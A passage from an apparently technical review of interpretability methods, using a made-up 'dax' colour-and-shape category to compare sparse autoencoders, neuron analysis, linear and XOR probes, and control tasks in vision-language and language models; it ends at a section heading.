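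*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that conflicting cues show which cue dominates when they disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. This criticism also applies to the dax task. A model with a = 3 and b = 2 follows colour for every red sphere and blue cube, although shape provides two fifths of its score for a red cube. Testing grey cubes would reveal that the model also uses shape. If grey contributes nothing, the model gives a grey cube a score of 2, or an 88 per cent probability of "dax", whereas a model that used only colour would give it 50 per cent.

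### Colour words in the wrong ink

In the Stroop task, another classic test of conflicting cues, people see a colour word such as RED in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. The word slows them down and causes mistakes. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave this task to CLIP, SigLIP-2 and six models that generate text in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. Their main set combined ten colour words with ten ink colours, so the word and the ink did not match in 90 of the 100 pictures.

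For those 90 pictures, CLIP chose the correct description of the word in 97.8 per cent of cases and the correct description of the ink in 20 per cent. SigLIP-2 scored 100 per cent on the word and 5 to 6 per cent on the ink. Most of the generative models also tended to report the word when asked for its colour. Among models given the standard question, LLaVA named only the ink most often, but in just 54.4 per cent of cases.

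CLIP's errors depended on whether the word was readable. About 78 per cent of its answers matched the ink colour when Teker and her co-authors scrambled the letters into nonwords, and all of them did when the letters blended into the background. CLIP can evidently recognise the colours, but a readable word usually overrides them.

They also looked for the cause in CLIP's image embeddings. The vectors for words had an average length of 6.36, compared with 2.99 for ink colours, and the ink vectors pointed in similar directions (their average cosine similarity was 0.79). Replacing one word's vector with another's always moved the embedding closer to the description of the new word, but replacing ink colour vectors in the same way succeeded in only 36.67 per cent of cases. This fits the idea that the cue with the larger signal dominates. However, the larger signal and the dominance of words may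 both result from CLIP's training, and the team ran this analysis only on CLIP.

In the Stroop task, the written word RED names one of the possible answers, whereas in the dax task, a cube has no prior connection with "dax". The models' strong preference for words over ink colour therefore doesn't imply that they would favour shape over colour when finetuned. None of the models was finetuned on the Stroop task, either.

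### When the other attribute is still encoded

One objection to this view is that a model that calls every red sphere a dax may still encode shape. Several of these studies provide evidence of this. Hermann and Lampinen could often partly decode the attribute the model did not come to rely on, even after training had made it less accessible.

The most direct evidence comes from asking different questions about the same pictures. Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink correctly in 31.1 per cent of the conflicting pictures when they told it to ignore the word, and in 60 per cent when they asked only for the ink colour. Across nine further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent. Because only the question changed, the model must have had access to the colour even when its answer followed the word. Gavrikov and colleagues similarly moved a model's shape bias between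 49 and 72 per cent by changing the prompt, with little effect on accuracy.

The objection would refute a claim that the model represents only one attribute, but a model can represent both attributes and rely on only one. When the vision encoder and projector are frozen, for example, the visual tokens still contain shape information even if the model's label depends only on colour.

A researcher can check both claims on one finetuned model by showing it a red sphere and a red cube, asking "What shape is this?" about each, and comparing the two images' scores for "dax". If the model names both shapes correctly and the scores are the same, it can identify the shapes but doesn't use them when scoring "dax".

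## The view that the answer depends on how features are extracted

The first three views disagree about what a finetuned model has learned, but they all assume that it has features of a definite kind for researchers to find. On a fourth view, the question of whether the model represents colour and shape separately or jointly has no answer until a researcher chooses a method for dividing activations into features, and different methods may give different answers.

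The case for this view is strongest for an additive code. Take three colours (red, blue and green) and three shapes (square, circle and triangle), and suppose that the activation for each coloured shape is exactly the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, then describe all nine activations without error. So do nine features, one for each coloured shape. The activations alone therefore can't determine which list to use, and a method that returns a single list must rely on some other criterion. For the sparse autoencoder, a popular method of this kind, that criterion is the training objective, which favours the list of nine.

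### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that a researcher trains on the activations of the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x of n numbers into the strengths f of m units called latents, where m is usually much larger than n. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

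x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the simplest version, σ replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, and the rebuilt activation is a constant plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. The linear representation hypothesis also describes activations as sums of this form, so it is natural to read the latents as the model's features.

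Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from many latents, none of which would need to be interpretable. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest latents for each input.

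Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If the top pictures for one latent were all red cubes, that would suggest, but not prove, that the model has a feature for red cubes.

### Six latents or nine

The example with three colours and three shapes, from Smith's (2024) informal essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, shows why that conclusion may be mistaken. Suppose the red and square directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation for a red square is their sum. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct this activation.

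| Dictionary | Latents needed for all nine objects | Latents active for a red square | Sum of strengths | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 6 | red at 1, square at 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Joint | 9 | red square at √2 | 1.41 | 0 |

The joint latent points along the diagonal between the red and square directions. Because the diagonal is shorter than the two sides combined, the joint latent gives the same perfect reconstruction with a 29 per cent lower penalty. The gap is wider under a penalty that counts active latents, since the joint code uses one and the separate code uses two. Both penalties therefore favour nine joint latents when the autoencoder has room for them, even though the activations come from an additive code.

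The joint latent also has to stay off for red circles and blue squares. The encoder can do this by computing √2 × (red + square − 1) and setting negative values to zero. Apart from the factor √2, this is the same calculation as the red + cube − 1 unit that can detect red cubes inside a model. Here, however, the autoencoder applies the cut-off, which gives the latent an interaction term that the activations it reads don't have. Finding such a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has a joint feature.

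Separate latents would be stronger evidence for separate features, at least in a small dictionary. In a model with a purely local code, each of the nine coloured shapes has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. If an autoencoder with only six latents used three for colour and three for shape, it would leave at least 4/9 of the activations' squared length unexplained. If it used them for six of the nine pairs, it would leave 1/3, because it would miss three objects and reconstruct the other six exactly. The autoencoder is therefore unlikely to learn separate colour and shape latents from a model that stores only pairs.

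The bias towards joint latents weakens as the colour and shape parts differ more in strength. If the red part has strength a and the square part strength b, a joint latent alone reconstructs both at their average, leaving an error of (a − b)²/2. For strengths of 1.1 and 0.9 the error is 0.02, so a joint latent gives a lower loss than separate ones once λ exceeds about 0.03. For strengths of 1.6 and 0.4 the error is 0.72, and separate latents give the lower loss at any ordinary λ. Varying the vividness of the colours independently of the clarity of the shapes should therefore help an autoencoder separate colour from shape.

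### Evidence from tiny artificial networks

An informal post from 2024 made the general argument with three features, two common and one rare. An autoencoder with three latents could give each feature its own. It could also learn one latent for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, leaving the rare feature out. This causes errors only when the rare feature appears, but it lets the autoencoder activate one latent instead of two whenever the common features appear together, which is often. Adding latents may not help, because the autoencoder can use them for the same pair in different proportions.

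Another group tested this the same year on a tiny network that compressed four features into two numbers. Two of the features stood for colours and two for shapes, and every input had one of each. In the first dataset, the two features of an input were always equally strong, and the autoencoders mostly learned colour-shape pairs. A reader objected that the equal strengths left the inputs pointing in only four directions, all diagonal, so pairs were the natural description of the data and learning them was not an error. The group agreed that the features in the data were not the ones they had intended.

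In the second dataset the two strengths varied independently, and the autoencoders learned the pairs even more clearly. This differs from the result of the calculation with 1.6 and 0.4 because the geometry was different. The network had stored its two "colours" as opposite ends of one line and its two "shapes" as opposite ends of another. With this arrangement, a second pair latent can correct the first. For example, the red-square latent plus some of the red-circle latent represents an input that is strongly red and weakly square, because their shape parts partly cancel. The reconstruction is perfect, and when strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the latents sum to 0.94 on average, compared with 1 for separate colour and shape latents.

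The dax grid with two colours and two shapes has the same geometry when its code is additive, because the colour part for blue is the colour part for red with its sign reversed. Varying the vividness of the colours is therefore less useful there than in a larger grid where each colour has its own direction.

The group also tried a set of inputs in which three quarters contained only one feature. More of the autoencoders then found the separate features, though not reliably. Adding a penalty on non-perpendicular directions, as the earlier post had proposed, did not help. Dax pictures are closer to the worst case, because a rendered object always has both a colour and a shape. Adding plain fields of colour and colourless outlines to the autoencoder's training data would at least give it examples of each attribute alone.

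### Larger dictionaries and their parts

These networks were very small. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same behaviour in language models. The paper calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find such a set.

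Their first method, stitching, compares dictionaries of different sizes. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and used two existing ones for Gemma 2 2B. They then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error repeats information the smaller dictionary already covered, which is now counted twice.

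Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of the unmatched latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and when that phrase appeared, the smaller dictionary's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. But some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

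To take such latents apart, they trained another autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents, using each direction as one training example. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It split one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

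The parts explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. In a separate check, a language model used descriptions of the parts to pick the matching latent out of five. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. However, the four wrong options were random, and unrelated topics such as Einstein and rugby are easy to tell apart.

The more convincing result is that the parts resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders of a similar size. Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar latent from such an autoencoder, retrained the encoder, and lost only a little accuracy. The latents in large dictionaries therefore seem to be built largely from those in small ones.

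This result doesn't show that the small-dictionary latents are the real features. Almost half of the variance remained unexplained, and some of it could be specific to the combination, as the interaction term is for a colour-shape pair. The meta-SAE also has the same bias towards combinations. Given the nine joint directions from the toy example and nine latents of its own, it can copy each direction with a single latent at strength 1, whereas building a direction from separate red and square latents takes 0.71 of each, or 1.41 in total. It splits the combinations only when it has too few latents to copy them, as in the GPT-2 experiment, where it had one latent for every 21 directions. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods do not identify canonical units, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

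### Too few active latents

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and L0, the average number of latents that should be active per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a wrong L0 also mixes features together.

They generated artificial activations from known features so that they could check the latents against those features. In one test, five features were each present 40 per cent of the time, so each input had two on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then set L0 to 1.8 and initialised another autoencoder with the correct features. Training moved it away from this solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the first feature tended to be absent in the presence of the others, this component was negative.

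A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by their error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct features. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also mixed features, though many latents were still correct.

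In the toy example with three colours and three shapes, an additive code has two features per object. If the autoencoder can use only one latent per object, it needs nine joint latents to reach zero error. If it can use two and there is no further penalty, six separate latents and nine joint latents both reach zero error, and which set it learns depends on the random starting values unless the feature strengths vary. Changing the number of latents allowed per object can therefore change the result from joint to undecided.

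Correlations in the autoencoder's training data also matter. A balanced grid shows every colour equally often with every shape. But if the autoencoder is trained on finetuning pictures from two opposite cells of the grid, red and cube always occur together, and the data give it no basis for separating them. Even choosing the right L0 does not solve this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a method for finding that L0, based on how strongly the latents' directions overlap with arbitrary inputs. In their larger artificial test, the overlap was smallest at an L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B, the method gave roughly the L0 at which the latents were most useful for classification. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have an L0 that is too low.

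### Dictionaries for image encoders

Leask and colleagues worked only with language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with language models and artificial data. Papadimitriou and colleagues worked with vision-language embeddings. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on image encoders including CLIP and SigLIP, using ordinary photographs. Neither of these last two groups reports testing whether the latents for a grid of colours and shapes are separate or joint.

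Pach and colleagues scored each unit on monosemanticity, the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. People asked to pick the more coherent of two sets of images agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time. The latents scored far higher than the individual entries of the encoders' activations, and scores rose as the dictionaries became wider and sparser.

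A score of this kind is higher for narrow latents. In a constructed example, two pictures have a similarity of 1 if they match in colour and shape, 0.5 if they match in only one and 0 if they match in neither. A latent that responds equally to red squares, red circles and red triangles then scores 0.67, while one that responds only to red squares scores 1, even though "red" is just as clear a meaning as "red square". The wide, sparse dictionaries that score highest are also the most likely to contain joint latents, however the encoder itself represents colour and shape.

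### Whether there is a right list of features

The evidence from autoencoders suggests that either the model has definite features that autoencoders distort, or there is no correct list of features to find. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when he wrote his essay, argues against the assumption that a correct list must exist.

Smith distinguishes the weak claim that models represent many things as directions, which he considers well supported, from the strong claim that directions are all there is to a model's computation. What he calls the strong feature hypothesis combines the strong claim with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If this hypothesis is true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.

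He objects that nobody can say which concepts are simple. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds, and a dictionary can go on splitting it until it has one latent for every training example. He also argues that a program may need variables that correspond to nothing in its input, such as a counter of repeated steps. His most far-reaching objection concerns knowledge that a system has without storing it anywhere in particular, which he calls tacit, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched many moves ahead, but the reason for that choice may not be stored anywhere in the program.

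A model could know what a dax is in this tacit way. If it adds a red score to a cube score and applies a cut-off, it treats red cubes as a category, even though no direction represents them before the answer. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and should have called the essay "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He still considers autoencoders useful for exploration.

A second informal post reaches a more permissive conclusion through a thought experiment much like the dax task. A vision-language model learns to name red and blue cubes and eggs. One researcher describes a layer by two variables, redness and cubeness. Another describes it by four kinds of object, as a software tester might group inputs that a program should treat alike. A third lists the model's response to each of the 20 pictures in the dataset. All three descriptions can be correct, and each has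 a use. The post places them on a spectrum from memorised examples, through the analysis of cases, to the basic steps of the computation. It suggests that when an argument about a network's features gets stuck, researchers should ask what the network computes.

This is a good reason not to treat "feature" as having one meaning, but the question about colour and shape can still be answered, because descriptions that match on the training pictures can differ on new ones. Suppose a researcher fits both toy dictionaries to eight of the nine coloured shapes, leaving out the red square. If the model's code is additive, the separate latents reconstruct the red square perfectly. The joint dictionary has no latent for it and the other eight stay off, so the error is 2, the activation's entire squared length. If the model's code is purely local, the separate latents fail too. The held-out error therefore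 depends on the model as well as the dictionary.

The interaction term is computed from averages over cells that the researcher defines, without a dictionary, so no sparsity setting can create or remove it. But it depends on the layer and the token, and a model may have an additive code at one layer and joint features at the next. The question therefore has to specify a layer and a token, but the answer doesn't depend on the extraction tool.

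### Reading the network's own neurons

Another response is to do without a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers gave up too early on a network's own neurons. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote some of the studies that had made neurons look hopeless.

Researchers had turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known such neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V-shaped contour, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

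He blames the other confusing neurons in InceptionV1 mainly on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had different neurons for specific cars. The fineness of the categories here depends on the network rather than on the researcher's settings.

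He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He argues that many neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one. For example, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

These percentages depend on what counts as a single meaning, as Cammarata acknowledges. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he rechecked 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70 per cent, whereas his 2023 project had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but points out that the two figures in the much-repeated jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent are not comparable. IBTimes UK reports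 that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. A technical companion paper had not yet been published.

The difficulty in the dax task is defining what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron that responds at 1 to red cubes and at 0.3 to other red objects could be called a red-cube neuron or a red neuron with a preference for cubes. Both descriptions fit the same responses, so the researcher should report the neuron's response to every cell of the grid.

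Neurons have one advantage over latents because their cut-off is part of the network. A neuron that responds to red cubes and nothing else in the grid therefore meets the minimum requirement for a joint feature. But not every number in an activation is a neuron in this sense. In the Qwen vision-language models, each entry of a visual token is a weighted sum over many neurons of the merging network, with no cut-off of its own. The low scores that Pach and colleagues found for CLIP's own activations also come mostly from such sums, so they don't contradict Cammarata. His published percentages come from an image classifier and language models, and he did not test a model finetuned on a new category.

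Failing to find a red-cube neuron would be weak evidence that the model has no red-cube feature because, as Nanda also objects in the Hindustan Times report, neurons can matter in combination even when each has a clear meaning alone. Thorpe's distributed codes and the scheme of Hänni and colleagues both work this way.

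## What a probe can show

To use a probe, a researcher chooses a category in advance and tests whether a weighted sum of the activation's values can identify it, however many neurons that involves. This requires neither choosing a dictionary nor searching for single neurons. Researchers disagree about what a successful probe shows.

### Training and testing a probe

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It computes a score w·h + b from the activation h, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts the category when the score is positive. For the dax task, the procedure has five steps.

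1. Choose a layer and a token, but not the last token at the last layer, where the activation encodes the upcoming answer. In most language models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so if the picture comes before the question, the visual tokens reflect the picture alone.
2. Run the model on many pictures from every cell of the grid, with the same question each time, and record the chosen activation. If a cube covers 22 of 196 visual tokens, an average over all 196 is mostly background, so it is better to average the 22.
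3. Divide the pictures into a training set and a test set.
4. Adjust w and b until the probe predicts the training labels well. Settings such as the penalty on large weights should come from the training set too.
5. Test the probe on new pictures of the same colour-shape pairs, and then on a pair that was missing from its training set.

The probe's accuracy on its own training pictures is very weak evidence of what the model represents. When each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 pictures, including a random one.

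The split between training and test sets can also push a probe's accuracy below 50 per cent. Suppose the whole set has equal numbers of large and small daxes, but more of the large ones land in the training set. The probe may learn that large objects tend to be daxes, when the opposite is true in the test set. A researcher who renders the pictures can avoid this by generating the test set separately.

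### A successful "dax" probe

Suppose a dax is a red cube. If the code is additive, we should expect a probe for daxes to label new pictures almost perfectly, because a cut-off on the sum of the red and cube scores is itself a linear probe.

Suppose red shifts the activation by +1 along one axis and blue by −1, and cube and sphere do the same along a perpendicular axis, with no interaction term. Suppose also that pictures vary around these positions with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. A probe that adds the two coordinates and predicts "dax" when the sum is above 1 is still right about 99 per cent of the time.

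Testing a probe on a held-out pair doesn't show whether the model has a joint feature for red cubes, the "dax" category. If the model only adds separate colour and shape features, a probe trained without blue spheres will still score them lower than red spheres or blue cubes, and so correctly reject them. The probe would work even on the model before finetuning taught it the word "dax", because the probe's training labels mark the red cubes. An improvement after finetuning would be more interesting, but it could come from clearer colour and shape features.

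### Three sharper tests

The first of three better tests is an XOR probe, a linear probe trained to separate red cubes and blue spheres from red spheres and blue cubes. If the model encodes colour and shape additively, the average representations of the four combinations form a parallelogram, and no linear probe can separate the two pairs. An interaction term moves one pair above the plane of the parallelogram and the other below it, so a linear boundary can pass between them.

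Another test is to train a colour probe on cubes and run it on spheres. If the model stores red the same way for both shapes, the probe should still work. If the model has an unrelated direction for each colour-shape pair, learning to detect red cubes won't help the probe detect red spheres.

Neither probe measures the size of the interaction term. To measure it, the researcher divides the term's squared length by the sum of the squared lengths of the colour part, the shape part and the interaction term. This gives the interaction term's share of the variation between cell averages.

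The constructed example can also include an interaction that shifts red cubes and blue spheres by +0.2 along a third perpendicular axis and the other two cells by −0.2. This interaction accounts for 0.04/(1 + 1 + 0.04), or about 2 per cent, of the variation. The shift is two thirds the size of the noise, so a probe that reads the third axis is correct about 75 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of interaction.

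| Interaction shift | Share of variation between cell averages | XOR probe | Colour probe trained on cubes, tested on spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| ±0.2 | 2% | 75% | 99.9% |
| ±0.5 | 11% | 95% | 98.7% |
| ±1 | 33% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The last row has the same proportions as a purely local code. A researcher who used only the XOR probe would conclude from the second-to-last row that the model has joint features, while one who used only the colour probe would conclude that colour is separate. Both would be partly right, because the colour direction is nearly the same for cubes and spheres, but there is also a smaller direction specific to the pairing.

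Decoding something with a probe therefore does not show how large it is. When the noise is reduced from 0.3 to 0.1, the XOR probe's accuracy for a shift of 0.2 rises from 75 to 98 per cent, but the interaction's share stays at 2 per cent.

A probe could also score about 75 per cent without an interaction. If it predicts "exactly one of red and cube" for everything except blue spheres, it gets three of the four cells right and scores about 74 per cent in the example. Accuracy for each cell distinguishes the two cases, because a probe that uses the interaction is right about 75 per cent of the time in every cell, whereas one that uses the shortcut is almost always wrong on red cubes.

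Logistic regression shouldn't learn a shortcut of this kind when the cells are equal in size and equally noisy. Swapping both the colour and the shape leaves the XOR label unchanged, so the probe should give neither attribute any weight. The shortcut can return when the cells are unequal. If half of the pictures are red cubes and the other three cells split the rest equally, a probe can separate red cubes from everything else and score about 83 per cent on XOR without any interaction between colour and shape.

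The number of training pictures also matters, because the probe reaches 75 per cent only if it finds exactly the right axis. Suppose the activation has 4,096 numbers, each with noise of 0.3, and a simple probe uses the estimated interaction term as its direction. Its expected accuracy is 55 per cent with 81 training pictures per cell, 64 per cent with 1,000 and 73 per cent with 10,000. An XOR probe that barely beats chance may therefore have been trained on too few pictures.

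Having too few pictures has the opposite effect, raising the interaction's estimated share, because noise adds to the squared length of every estimated part. With 81 pictures per cell, the share would rise from 2 to about 22 per cent. One remedy is to estimate the interaction term separately from two halves of the pictures, multiply the two estimates entry by entry, and sum the products. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the sum is right on average. With 81 pictures per cell, its standard error is still nearly as large as the true value of 0.04, but with 1,000 it is less than a tenth of that value.

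### XOR probes in a language model

A successful XOR probe would be good evidence that training had created a joint feature if models had interaction terms only for the combinations they needed. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024), an informal post, gives reason to doubt that they do. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features for no obvious reason. Marks thought the claim was absurd and set out to disprove it.

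He used statements about where cities are, half of them negated ("The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar"), and put "Alice:" before some and "Bob:" before others. He then trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the full stop that ends each statement. One probe had to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice" or was negated, but not both. A language model has no obvious use for this combination, yet this probe and those for the other combinations he tried had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

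Marks also ran a version of the cubes-to-spheres test. A probe for whether a statement was true, trained on statements that began with "Alice", worked well on those that began with "Bob". A probe trained on ordinary statements worked less reliably on negated ones. These results puzzled him, because if the XOR directions were as strong as the basic ones, a probe trained under one condition should fail completely under the other, as in the last row of the table.

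The most likely explanation is that the XOR directions are weaker than those for the individual features. Among the main directions along which the activations varied, negation appeared on the first and Alice on the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

The replies offer several explanations for why the XORs are there, one of which is interference. A model may compute feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, for example because both rely on some of the same attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). A probe can detect even a small difference if it is consistent. Something similar could happen with daxes before the network processes the image, because light fades gradually across a red sphere but changes in steps between the faces of a red cube. A probe could then detect an interaction between colour and shape that has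 nothing to do with categories.

Another explanation is that a large network contains many random combinations of its features. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights and concluded that chance was not the explanation. However, a commenter's experiment seemed to show that small random networks can produce XORs. This agrees better with the proof by Hänni and colleagues that a wide random layer has a readable direction for every AND. The result may depend on how wide the network is and how clearly it encodes the original features.

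The result also doesn't hold in every case. One commenter, using a different model and product reviews, got over 90 per cent accuracy on the basic features but at most 75 per cent on their XOR, a result they called preliminary. Another noted that a probe can get 75 per cent from an OR readout alone, the same kind of shortcut as in the example above. In the small model Pythia-70M, accuracy rose above that level only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of training.

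A proof in the replies implies that a probe cannot read every XOR of two or more features from an activation of 5,120 numbers, the size in LLaMA-2-13B, if there are more than 24 features. Pairs such as colour and shape are well within this limit.

In the dax experiment, if an XOR probe already gets 90 per cent accuracy before finetuning, the same accuracy afterwards is no evidence of a new feature.

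The discussion also suggests improving the ordinary "dax" probe by using pictures that vary continuously in colour and shape. A commenter noted that a linear probe may fail to detect an AND of two such features. Suppose the pictures range evenly from blue to red and from sphere to cube, and a dax must be past the midpoint on both scales. In a noise-free additive code, the best linear probe classifies only about 92 per cent of them correctly, because it accepts some very red objects that are not quite cubes and rejects some that are only just past both midpoints. If the model has a feature that requires both properties, a probe could score higher.

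### From cubes to spheres

Training a probe under some conditions and testing it under others is a method from neuroscience, where it is called cross-condition generalisation. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used it in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* to define what it means for a group of neurons to represent something abstractly. Because the probe is tested on new conditions, rather than on new examples of the training conditions as in ordinary testing, it can succeed only if the geometry of the activations supports generalisation.

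Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to every way of dividing a task's conditions into two equal groups, whether or not the division had an obvious meaning. The four cells of the dax grid allow three such divisions: by colour, by shape and by XOR. In recordings from monkeys, several variables relevant to the task passed the test. The activity was also high-dimensional, which means that a linear probe could read many other divisions too. Simulated networks gave similar results. The middle rows of the table describe the same situation on a smaller scale, so a model can have both a reusable colour feature and a readable XOR.

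A probe can also score poorly when the code is perfectly additive. Suppose the colour and shape directions have equal strength but meet at 60 degrees instead of 90. Changing a cube to a sphere then also shifts the colour score, although the difference between red and blue stays the same. A colour probe trained on cubes still classifies blue spheres correctly, but the average red sphere scores exactly at the cut-off, so the probe is right for only about 75 per cent of all spheres.

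The parallelism score avoids this problem. The researcher subtracts the average representation of blue cubes from that of red cubes, does the same for spheres, and computes the cosine between the two differences. The score is 1 for any additive code, whatever the angle between the colour and shape directions. In the constructed example, it is 0.92 when the interaction shift is 0.2, 0.60 when the shift is 0.5, and 0 when the shift is 1. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) extends the score to variables with more than two values by averaging over pairs of values, so it also works for grids with six colours.

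The closest application to a nonsense-word task is in language models. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, showed models one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and had them answer "left" or "right" for a reward. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning, so the correct answer depended jointly on the word and a hidden context, much as an XOR label depends on colour and shape. A model that had worked out this structure could respond to one mistake by changing its answers for the other words too.

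Researchers recorded activations at the token just before the answer, leaving out the first and last layers to reduce the influence of the words themselves and the upcoming answer. In sessions where LLaMA and Qwen models made the inference, they encoded the context in an abstract format, according to both cross-condition generalisation and the parallelism score. Lower layers encoded which word the model had received, while the abstract context geometry was concentrated in the middle to higher layers.

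### What a control task controls for

A probe is itself trained, so its success may come partly from what it has learned rather than from how the model organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

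| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it was also much better at memorising. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

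The obvious control task for daxes gives each colour-shape pair a random label. This is useless in the two-by-two grid, because almost every random labelling is one of the rules under study. A six-by-six grid works better, but the result has to be interpreted differently because it depends on how the model encodes colour and shape. A linear probe on an additive code can get every cell right for fewer than 1 per cent of the ways to label the 36 cells with two labels, while a linear probe on a local code can learn all of them. High accuracy on the control task could therefore come from joint features in the model, which are what the researcher is looking for.

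*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection in general terms. Its method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations cannot contain the information needed for a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels using the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or many precise weights then gets a worse score, even if it is eventually accurate.

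Some studies shuffle the labels among the examples, which is a weaker control than it appears. Shuffling leaves no rule that carries over to the test set, so every probe should score near chance there, however well it memorises. Beating this control shows that the probe found a rule that carries over, but not that it is selective.

Shuffling is more useful when it keeps one source of information and destroys the other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this to probes that could have succeeded using only the position of a step in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the labels among steps at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes did better than this control. A dax researcher could shuffle the labels among red objects only. Colour would still be informative, and a probe that used only colour would get 75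 per cent with equal cells, both before and after the shuffle. Any higher accuracy from the real probe must come from shape or from the pairing.

### Encoder, projector and language model

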